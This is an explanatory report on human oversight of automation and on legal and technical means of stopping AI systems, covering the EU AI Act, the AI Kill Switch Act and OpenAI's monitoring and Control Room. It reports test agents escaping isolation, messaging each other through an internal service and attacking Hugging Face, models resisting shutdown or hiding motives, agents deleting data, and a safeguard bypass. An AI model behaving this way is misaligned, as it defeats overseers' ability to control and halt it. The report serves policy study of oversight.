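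An operator in this position has little real control but is the easiest person to identify afterwards. This is common enough to worry about, but it isn't universal. For example, regulators fined Knight Capital and Citigroup for trading accidents in which employees had made the immediate mistakes. The Tempe driver had more control than Elish's argument suggests, because she could have kept her eyes on the road.

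Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example to assess defendants or applicants for benefits. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some give officials the discretion to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms because a human reviewer makes them appear safe. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively.

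Green's evidence is mainly about algorithms that advise officials, who usually have more time than a driver does, but extra time doesn't guarantee good overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova and colleagues, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, so a ban on overrides would also have removed some good decisions.

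### When oversight works

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that could explain why some people oversee a system well and others fail. An overseer needs enough power to affect the system and its results, suitable access to information about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The riders at Davis station had the power to stop the escalator but may not have understood the danger. A pilot who lands from an unstable approach to stay on schedule has the power and the information, but their intentions conflict with the rule. The Tempe driver's distraction involves control and intentions, and Uber's late warning involves information.

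The four conditions help identify the weak point in an arrangement, but they don't specify how much of each an overseer needs. A company could claim to meet all four without testing whether its staff can stop the system.

Training can help, particularly if people practise with automation that fails. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although this didn't eliminate the problem. Airports apply the same idea by inserting false images of weapons into baggage scans, so that screeners regularly practise finding something they would otherwise rarely see. Bainbridge warned that simulations can't cover faults nobody has anticipated.

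The Civil Aviation Authority wants airlines to make go-around practice more realistic. Pilots often rehearse the manoeuvre fully prepared and from a standard point on the approach, but the hard cases happen close to the ground, in varied configurations and at awkward speeds. The authority also recommends standard calls, so that when the monitoring pilot announces that the approach is unstable, the other pilot already knows the required response.

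General training in AI may help less. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. The errors therefore had a substantial effect despite the training, but the study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced that effect.

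The effort of intervening also affects whether people do it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check image labels that an AI system had suggested. Participants who had to correct the mistakes they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. This is the first good experimental support in this field for Herrmann's view that people avoid an interruption when it creates work for them, though labelling images is very different from stopping a machine.

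Blajev and Curtis think automated alerts for unstable approaches could be the most effective way to improve pilots' decisions. An alert takes some judgement away from a pilot who wants to land, and it is hard to ignore if it sounds only when something is wrong. Frequent alerts are easier to ignore. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug-safety warnings in hospitals and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so doctors often had good reason to override them.

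Road crash data allow a rare comparison between warning a person and letting the machine act. Jessica Cicchino (2017), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, compared crash rates for cars with and without forward collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27 per cent less often than cars with neither system. For cars that also had automatic braking, the reduction was 50 per cent. Warnings helped, but a large part of the benefit came from braking that didn't require the driver to respond.

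### Stops that nobody needed

When anyone can use a stop control, someone will sometimes use it for no good reason. An escalator slows gradually in a routine halt, but its emergency stop takes effect immediately and can throw riders off balance. If a rider is hurt, it may be impossible to find out who pressed the button. Perez cites a 1997 case against the department store Saks, in which Maryland's highest court refused to infer from an escalator's sudden stop that the operator had been negligent.

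On trains, misuse of passenger alarms mainly causes delay. The British operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Misuse has been punishable by law since the first passenger alarms. London's current railway byelaws allow people to stop an escalator only in an emergency, and make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". A passenger who honestly and reasonably mistakes steam for smoke should therefore be safe from a fine, but a frightened person may not know this.

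Hiding the control is a worse solution. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

Professionals may deserve protection when they are needlessly cautious, even if their caution costs money. The Civil Aviation Authority wants airlines to assure crews that they will never face a penalty for going around from an unstable approach. It still lets the captain land if a specific hazard makes going around more dangerous, but it does not count lack of confidence, an awkward schedule or busy airspace as such a hazard.

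## Stop requirements in AI law

Escalator and railway rules regulate the use of stop controls that already exist, but few laws require anyone to build a means of stopping an AI system. Under those that do, the company that supplies or uses the system usually decides when to stop it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known stop requirement. Under Article 14(4)(e), the supplier of a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or protect the supply of water and electricity, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

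Most AI agents are not classed as high-risk. An agent that sorts email or writes code is not high-risk merely because it can delete data, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to the agents that deleted Summer Yue's messages and PocketOS's database.

Suppose a water company uses an AI system to keep the pressure in its pipes within safe limits. It bought the system from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. The software firm must provide a way to stop the system and describe it in the instructions, and the water company must assign people who can use it. The Act doesn't define "safe state", so the software firm must also work out what the pumps should do after a halt. Switching them all off could let dirty groundwater seep into the pipes, while leaving them at their last setting could burst a pipe.

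Article 26(5) also requires the water company to suspend its use of the system, and to inform the supplier and the national regulator, if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. This duty covers only the water company's own use, so other utilities can keep running the same system until somebody warns them or a regulator intervenes.

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as the one the water company's system is built on. The European Commission may "request" that a model's developer restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is binding despite the wording, and Perez notes that a developer who refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own servers would stop it for every customer, but a recall could hardly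 reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### When the provisions apply

The duties on high-risk systems for uses such as hiring and water supply were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

| Provision | Who acts | Applies from |
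| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14(4)(e), stop button | The supplier builds it and the user's staff operate it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and water supply; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26(5), suspension | The organisation using the system | The same dates |
| Article 93, restriction or recall of a model | The European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

The delay did not apply to general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Their developers' duties began in August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*), and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. As of December 2026, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but the Act does not yet require any supplier to fit a stop button.

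### Who orders a halt, and on what evidence

No public authority can use the stop that Article 14 requires. If the water company's overseer does nothing, a national regulator can evaluate the system and order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the supplier fails to comply, the regulator can act itself. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use, so the regulator can have a running system disabled, but only after an evaluation.

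That pace suits some problems better than others. If a hiring system rejects too many older applicants, a regulator needs time to establish the pattern, and a few weeks' delay may be acceptable. If a control system is about to burst a water main, only the people on site can stop it in time.

Those people have limited evidence to act on. The water company's duty to suspend depends on what it has "reason to consider", but it can't inspect the underlying model, and the software firm writes the instructions it uses to monitor the system. Perez calls the duty's threshold a self-judging trigger, because the regulated company decides whether it has crossed it. Suspending the system also costs the company money, so it has a reason to wait for stronger evidence.

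A customer who notices brown water can complain to the regulator if she suspects a breach of the Act, but the regulator only has to take the complaint into account. For general-purpose models, a panel of independent scientists can alert the EU's AI Office to a risk, but the panel can't compel a developer to hand anything over. Perez contrasts this with aviation and railways, where regulators also depend on companies for information but have inspectors and investigators who can challenge that information.

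The Act can also move a duty away from the party best able to carry it out. If the water company substantially modified the system, it would become the legal supplier and take on the duty to provide the stop. The software firm would then owe the water company information and technical help, but mainly for proving compliance. The Act does not mention stopping the system in an emergency.

After a serious incident, the Act requires the water company to tell the supplier first and then the regulator. The supplier then has up to 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died and 2 for the most disruptive incidents. The Act does not require anyone to confirm to another party that the system has stopped running.

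Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice, promising to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable. The risks listed in the code include losing the ability to shut down a model, but the developer judges whether a model's risks are acceptable.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Laws in Korea and Vietnam give officials more direct powers, and Chinese rules allow regulators to suspend a service.

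| Law | Who may halt | What justifies a halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korea, informatisation act (2020) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea, AI act (2026) | The science minister | A breach of the act, established by an investigation |
| Vietnam, AI law (2026) | Developers and providers, or the responsible state agency | A serious incident |
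| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider, or regulators | Illegal content for the provider; refusal to make corrections, or serious circumstances, for regulators |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider, or regulators | A major security threat for the provider; refusal to make corrections, or serious circumstances, for regulators |

Korea's older act comes closest to letting the state order an emergency stop. An agency head can request an "emergency shutdown" of an AI service, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the act only allows the science minister to recommend that companies build the function, so an official could request a shutdown that the company has no way to carry out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every agency has it and no particular one must be ready to use it.

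The newer Korean act requires companies to manage risks and assign human oversight to high-impact systems, but it mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into ways to implement such shutdowns.

Vietnam's law has the clearest division of labour, because the state agency can order a suspension after a serious incident whether or not the developer has refused to act. For systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026, the agency can also intervene before an incident if it determines that a system risks serious harm. This power lasts only for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. Letting the more precautionary power lapse first is odd, since agents are likely to be more capable in 2028 than they are now.

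China's 2023 measures mainly regulate content. A provider that finds illegal material must stop generating and distributing it, and regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. The rules on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026 and are closer to safety rules. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what to preserve during a halt. The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) unless someone is harmed, but an order to close the service would cost a large provider far more.

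### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, treaties, technical standards and companies' safety policies. Seven contain binding requirements to stop something: the EU Act, the two Korean acts, Vietnam's law, the two Chinese measures, and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law is a marginal case. If a customer modifies an image generator so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the company that licensed it must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the generator keeps running for everyone else.

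Of the seven requirements, only those in the EU Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law cover stopping an AI system in operation. The others cover suspending a service, stopping a flow of content or ending a customer's right to use a system.

The proportion of seven in 40 somewhat understates how common stop requirements are in AI law. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem, so counting them as one would give seven in 28. Another nine are standards and company or industry commitments, which aren't legally binding. Perez also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as a Texas statute that lets the state suspend an unsafe self-driving vehicle's authorisation. But the finding that none of the remaining laws specifies who may restart a system, or on what evidence, still holds because it is based on their wording.

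The three laws that cover running systems also have different gaps. The EU requires systems to have a stop function but gives officials no power to order its use. Korean officials can order a system stopped, but companies do not have to build in a way to stop it. Vietnam comes closest to combining the two approaches. Its law requires companies to use technical measures after an incident, but does not specify that they must have a working shutdown ready beforehand.

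Many countries have no stop requirement in AI law. Perez lists Australia, Canada, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom among those with no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### The order of June 2026

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems either. The Commerce Department instead used export controls to issue the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Because export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, the order covered only foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. It came three days after the public release of Fable 5, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a news report that Perez cites.

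The legal tool was a poor fit for the problem. The government was worried about a way around the models' safeguards, which Americans could use as easily as foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, the order would have left the bypass open to everyone in the country. Because Anthropic couldn't, the order shut out everyone, including customers who had nothing to do with the bypass.

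The government did not publish the order, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This request is reasonable. It is hard to judge whether the halt was justified without knowing what the government knew. The halt worked in that both models went offline quickly and Anthropic fixed the bypass.

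President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security earlier that month. It asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release, but expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. It assigned security tasks to several officials, none of whom was involved in the halt. Later in June, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that recommends audits and internal controls but contains nothing on halting a system.

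### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that run such a system or a product that incorporates one, offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

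The companies would have to maintain controls ranging from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These matter because a company whose only control is drastic has good reason not to use it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after a "covered incident". The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines four kinds of incident:

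- something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control

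A company under an order would have to save the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its operating records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance, whereas the EU Act doesn't require anyone to verify a halt. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

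Ignoring an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that only just qualifies, with $500 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. The government could also sue, which would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

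One clause could weaken the bill considerably. It excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late report or a missing log, but a company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency because of a software fault might also have 30 days to fix the fault without penalty.

### Whether the bill fits the incidents behind it

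The sponsors cite the June order and a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill as addressing the problems both incidents caused. It is not clear that the Secretary could have ordered a halt in either case.

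The bypass that worried the government in June does not seem to match any of the bill's four kinds of incident. Nobody had shown that a model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors, pursued a goal of its own or caused harm on the scale the bill requires. The bill would therefore have given the government a proper procedure for halting a model, but that procedure apparently would not have covered this bypass.

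The July incident looks more like loss of control, but the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. The department could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, while a company could argue that the whole episode arose from a test. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a system escapes.

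In other respects the definition is very broad. Agents pursue unintended goals fairly often, usually in trivial ways, and the definition, read literally, could allow the Secretary to act because an agent booked the wrong flight. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which limits the practical danger, but the department would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

### Other bills and California's order

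The House referred the Kill Switch Act to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Moran was still its only cosponsor when Perez described it in October. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), writing on 12 November in *AI Kill Switches*, also mention a Senate bill, S. 5417, and kill-switch legislation from Representative Tom Kean. All three were still proposals at that time. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, and it hasn't become law either. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

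In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and any versions of it they controlled. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The PAUSE Act, a narrower proposal in 2026, concerned companion chatbots. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the conversation. The proposal did not become law.

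California has a reporting law, S.B. 53, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in its current form in January 2027. Developers must report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Neither law gives the authority receiving the report power to stop the model.

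On 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom issued executive order N-9-26, which revived parts of the 2024 bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order gave state agencies two main tasks, which were to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models by 16 November and to propose ways of placing independent verifiers inside AI companies (Mills, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, 2026). The order itself did not require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Five days after issuing the order, Newsom named the people who would help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

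Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They cover a wide range of AI risks, and LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) singles out a kill switch for dangerous releases. The recommendations are not binding on companies, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will be largely responsible for turning the kill switch proposal into law.

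### The case for a legal power to stop AI

The sponsors mainly argue that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers see the July escape as evidence that the country can't rely on companies' voluntary commitments. The sponsors also argue that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June and that a dedicated power would be clearer for everyone. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The result shows that the idea is popular, but a question about whether powerful machines should have an off switch provides little evidence of who people want to control it.

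One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, compares a kill switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. Customers may well trust an agent more if they know its developer can stop it. But the comparison supports the bill's duty to build a shutdown mechanism better than it supports a government department's power to order a shutdown, because drivers control their own brakes.

Perez provides some evidence on whether capability or authority is the bigger gap. He had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI, and reviewed many of the difficult cases himself. Nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the incidents. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but missing, and he attributes 506 of these to missing legal authority. A large part of the 506 comes from deepfakes and similar content, because his method classed most harm from such content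 as a legal gap.

Agents and other highly autonomous systems showed the reverse pattern, with 30 technical gaps and five legal ones. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so this is weak evidence about the systems that worry Congress. Still, it suggests that a power to order a shutdown would often be useless for agents unless the law also required companies to build in a way to shut them down.

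### Objections

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a halt, what it would stop and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act settles who would order it fairly well by naming one official. It is weaker on what the order would stop, because an order to a developer may not reach everything an agent has set in motion, and different companies control the points at which someone could halt the agent. The term "loss of control" is broad, which leaves the Secretary much discretion over when a halt is justified.

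Feldgoise and colleagues are more concerned with collateral damage. Disconnecting a data centre affects every customer who relies on it, far more people than disconnecting one chip would. They argue that officials need to know where an incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to check that it worked. Blocking one account may be enough to stop a malicious user, but an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broad measures at once.

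The bill's supporters can reply that it includes graduated measures and requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. Those provisions would help only if someone had worked out in advance which hospitals or banks depend on a model and what they would do without it. Perez therefore proposes requiring such institutions to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, for example by keeping the ability to triage patients without AI.

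Shutdown may also fail because the model resists it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models can copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have already caught models trying all three. These behaviors are a reason to keep the shutdown mechanism out of the model's reach, and they strengthen the case for testing it. They are a weak argument against having one, since most of the systems people need to stop will not resist being shut down.

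Congressman Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect models that anyone can download, according to his office's *AI kill switch bill*. He called these models difficult because their developers can't fix them once they are on the internet. Shutting down hosted models could push some malicious users towards downloaded ones.

The power could also be abused. An administration could use a vague incident as a pretext to punish a company it dislikes, and the public would have trouble checking, because the bill exempts the companies' nonpublic submissions from disclosure laws. Unlike an OSHA closure, the order would take effect before any court reviewed it. If the Secretary did not answer a request for reconsideration within five days, the bill would treat the request as denied.

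It is reasonable to let the government act before a judge rules, because a delay could make an order useless against a system that is spreading through computer networks. The bill also requires a report to Congress on each order, but it sets no expiry date and no conditions for switching a system back on, so a company could remain shut down long after the danger had passed. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, lapse after a short period unless the government shows a fresh need, and specify who can certify that it is safe to resume. These changes would hardly hinder an emergency response and would make a politically motivated shutdown much harder to sustain.

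Outsiders could also misuse a shutdown mechanism. If a system accepts shutdown commands from anyone who plausibly claims to be an official, an attacker could turn off a hospital's software with a convincing message. Anyone can be allowed to stop an escalator because the worst result is usually a few bruises, but a command that halts a model for millions of users has to come with proof of who sent it. Checking that proof must be fast enough for the halt to happen in time.

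## How deployed AI agents are stopped

A genuine shutdown order still has to reach the part of the agent that is causing the harm. An agent usually depends on computers belonging to several companies, and halting one computer can leave the others carrying out the agent's instructions.

### Following one payment

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The model runs on a hosting company's servers. A program on a rented cloud server sends the model the invoices, reads the payment requests it generates as text, logs in to the wholesaler's bank and submits each payment.

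One afternoon the agent starts paying invoices twice. By the time the bookkeeper notices, it has submitted 60 duplicate payments. The bank has completed 20 and is holding the other 40 for its five o'clock run. The agent has also asked a second agent, which runs elsewhere, to search last year's invoices and pay any that look unpaid.

| Where the halt happens | Who can do it | What it stops | What keeps running |
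| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The company hosting it | New output, so the agent can't choose further steps | Queued payments and any script the agent has started |
| Program that runs the agent | The wholesaler | The agent's next request to the bank | Queued payments and the second agent |
| Bank login | The wholesaler or the bank | New payments from any program using that login | Queued payments, and the agent's work in other accounts |
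| Payment queue | The wholesaler or the bank | The 40 waiting payments | The agent, which can submit more |
| Cloud server | The wholesaler or the cloud provider | The program and everything else on that server | Queued payments and the second agent |
| Network | The network's operator | Traffic to or from the blocked addresses | The agent, which may find another route |
| Chips | The data centre's operator | All work on those chips, including other customers' | Queued payments, and copies of the model on other chips |

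The bookkeeper needs several of these halts. She should probably revoke the agent's bank login before cancelling the 40 waiting payments, because otherwise the agent can submit more while she works. But if the agent has been using her own login, revoking it locks her out of the queue too, which is a good reason to give an agent its own login.

Shutting down the cloud server erases the program's list of paid invoices if the list was kept only in memory, and the bookkeeper then has to reconstruct it from bank records. If she stops only the program, the server may start it again, because operators often set servers to restart programs that crash.

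The second agent is the easiest to miss because the bookkeeper may not know that it exists. Revoking the bank login stops that agent's payments only if it uses the same login.

Feldgoise and colleagues call places like these intervention levels. The levels range from the chips and power supply to the software and networks through which an agent acts, and they match the layers of the technology only roughly. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the halt and are not necessarily the system's developers. An owner can act narrowly or broadly at any level. For example, a network operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many.

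The framework is useful mainly because it requires anyone who orders a halt to identify which company must carry it out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes between developers, which build models, inference providers, which host and run them, and deployers, which offer models or products based on them to users. One company may have several of these roles. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that a company running an agent on somebody else's model can halt only its own integration. The wholesaler can therefore stop its own duplicate payments, but if the fault lies in the model, other customers' agents may keep making the same mistake.

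Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs to continue. Salesforce claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for services that check those credentials, but blocking them would not stop a payment that the bank has already accepted.

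Halting an AI system at its chips is meant for cases where nobody can stop it in a gentler way, and would be far too broad a response to a few duplicate payments. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid authorisation, so that withholding it would cut off a system's computing power. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against skilled attackers. Countries with access to such chips would also have to coordinate, since a system could otherwise run on chips without the mechanism.

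### What users can stop, and how often they do

The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with developers. It found no documented way to stop four of them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and automations built with n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

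These products may have undocumented features, and they may have changed since 2025. But people can hardly use a control in an emergency if they can't find out about it beforehand. The bookkeeper would also be tempted to wait if the control were all-or-nothing, because stopping the payment agent would stop the wholesaler's delivery and customer service agents too.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how people use approval and interruption when both are available, based on sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn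 is the work the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user.

Anthropic interprets the data as showing that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Watching is a reasonable way to supervise a programming agent, because approving hundreds of harmless commands is tedious and soon becomes automatic. The data fit other explanations too. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who trusted it from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

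Most of these interruptions were probably not emergencies. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often users catch a harmful action in time. Measuring that would require knowing how many such actions they missed.

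Agents also become harder to watch as they work for longer. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Such questions help when the model recognises that it is unsure, but Summer Yue's agent had lost the instruction to wait and so had no reason to ask.

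### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, discovered an intruder in its systems. The intruder was not one of Hugging Face's own agents, so the company had no agent to interrupt. According to Perez, the company's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the activity without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later.

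Those agents were in the hacking test described earlier. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but had no control over agents running on OpenAI's servers. Until OpenAI identified them, Hugging Face didn't know whom to ask to halt them. Blocking them at one company would not necessarily have kept them from attacking another.

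OpenAI's own systems showed signs of trouble. The agents had used an internal software package service as a message board and a route to the internet. The service became unstable and went down on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security response the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Removing a channel only delays agents if they can rebuild it. The message board came back after a wipe, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

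A reliable way to identify the agents might have shortened the four days. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents. If the agents' traffic had carried a label naming their operator, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day. However, an agent that has broken out of a test may not keep its label, so the operator also needs to log what leaves its network.

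Immediately after the incident, OpenAI halted far more than the agents involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. On 18 August, many jobs involving its upcoming model Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Such a broad halt is easier to justify for research jobs than for a public service.

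OpenAI has since claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, Axios reports. This may well be true, since OpenAI admits that it did not previously monitor every training and test run that used tools. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and an alert does not by itself stop an agent.

### Thirty minutes to check, 35 seconds to halt

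OpenAI has published two figures about stopping its agents, for different stages. The longer one, 30 minutes, covers the decision. According to Goryachev, the company told 31 members of Congress on 2 September 2026 that researchers and security engineers had that long to verify an alert. He notes that this is not the time OpenAI needs to stop an agent.

OpenAI announced in August that monitoring software pages its safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

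Requiring teams to pause when they are unsure probably matters more than the exact time limit. At Knight Capital, staff kept looking for the cause while the router kept trading. Under OpenAI's rule, staff who are still looking after half an hour should pause the job and then continue investigating.

The alert can also take time. Software inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If both the alert and the check took the full time, the agent would have an hour before anyone ordered a halt. That may be soon enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but not a deletion that takes nine seconds. For fast actions, OpenAI has to rely on limiting what the agent can reach. The monitoring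 also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI also presented the system in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026.

Every OpenAI research job has to ask a server for each new piece of model output. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the server refuses the job's next request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because servers temporarily store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

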